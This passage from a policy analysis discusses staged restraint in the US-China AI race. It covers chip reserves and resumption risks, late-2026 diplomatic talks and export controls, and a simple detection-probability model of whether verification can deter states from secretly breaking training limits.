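Being one posture ahead of the other side becomes more dangerous with each step. A country in a paused race whose rival is still in an open one can resume training with all its chips once it notices it is falling behind. If it has moved to restoration only while the rival keeps every chip running, its locked reserve may be too small to match a violation. If it has moved to incapacity, a rival with a reserve of 153,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six months, before the country had replaced its own chips, so the two sides would have to take this last step together.

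### Where the United States and China stand

By late 2026 the United States and China were still in an open race, but they had begun to talk. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two match closely, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". The countries also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

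Trump's position has shifted. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But when he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The country that is behind in AI has good reason to favour coordination, and the country that is ahead has good reason to resist it, so one would expect these positions even if both men were equally worried about AI.

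Trump and Xi agreed on one limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military action by itself. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. This kind of rule is also among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious effort.

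Meanwhile, both governments are tightening limits on what the other can obtain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week, including chips Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

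On 16 October, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would apply to companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners who use a model over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of some methods for designing stacked AI chips and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times's *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

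None of these measures limits how much either country may train at home, and they could make later verification harder. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was many years behind, but if it succeeds, inspectors could no longer rely on a few foreign companies to account for its chips.

More pressure for restraint comes from inside the laboratories. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each does better by racing,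 whatever the others do.

### Whether staged restraint invites cheating

Verification can change that calculation if it makes cheating a bad bet. Let p be the chance of detection, G what a government gains from an undetected violation and L what it loses if the other side finds out. Cheating then pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If G and L are equal, a detection rate just above 50 per cent is enough to deter. If G is ten times L, the rate has to exceed 91 per cent, and if it is a hundred times L, 99 per cent.

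Sceptics can argue that G is enormous, because a secret lead in AI might be decisive and permanent. No method available in 2026 comes close to a 99 per cent chance of detecting a state that hides tens of thousands of chips. L may also be small. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation, and a government that expects only a protest has little to lose. On this view, the more honest country would slow down while the other carried on in secret, and each would suspect the other of cheating.

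Supporters of an agreement reply that several methods can contribute to p, and that a cheating government could never be sure which engineer might talk. Harack and colleagues add that new ways of checking missiles made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible, so better verification can lead to agreements that politicians had thought impossible. The response to a violation can also reduce G. If the other side can match the new model within weeks, as "restoration only" is meant to allow, the violator gains little from moving first.

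If the limit is far below the point at which AI becomes decisive, one hidden run gains little, and the other side has time to find it before the next. But a small hidden site can break a limit that low. Negotiators would therefore have to choose between a high limit that they could check fairly well and a low one that would be safer if both sides kept to it.

Neither argument is a strong objection to the earliest steps, because a country gains almost nothing by cheating in a trial. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures before there is any limit to enforce. Each country could, for example, let the other's engineers test monitoring devices in one small data centre that does no secret work. If the devices failed, both would learn this before either had given up any chips.
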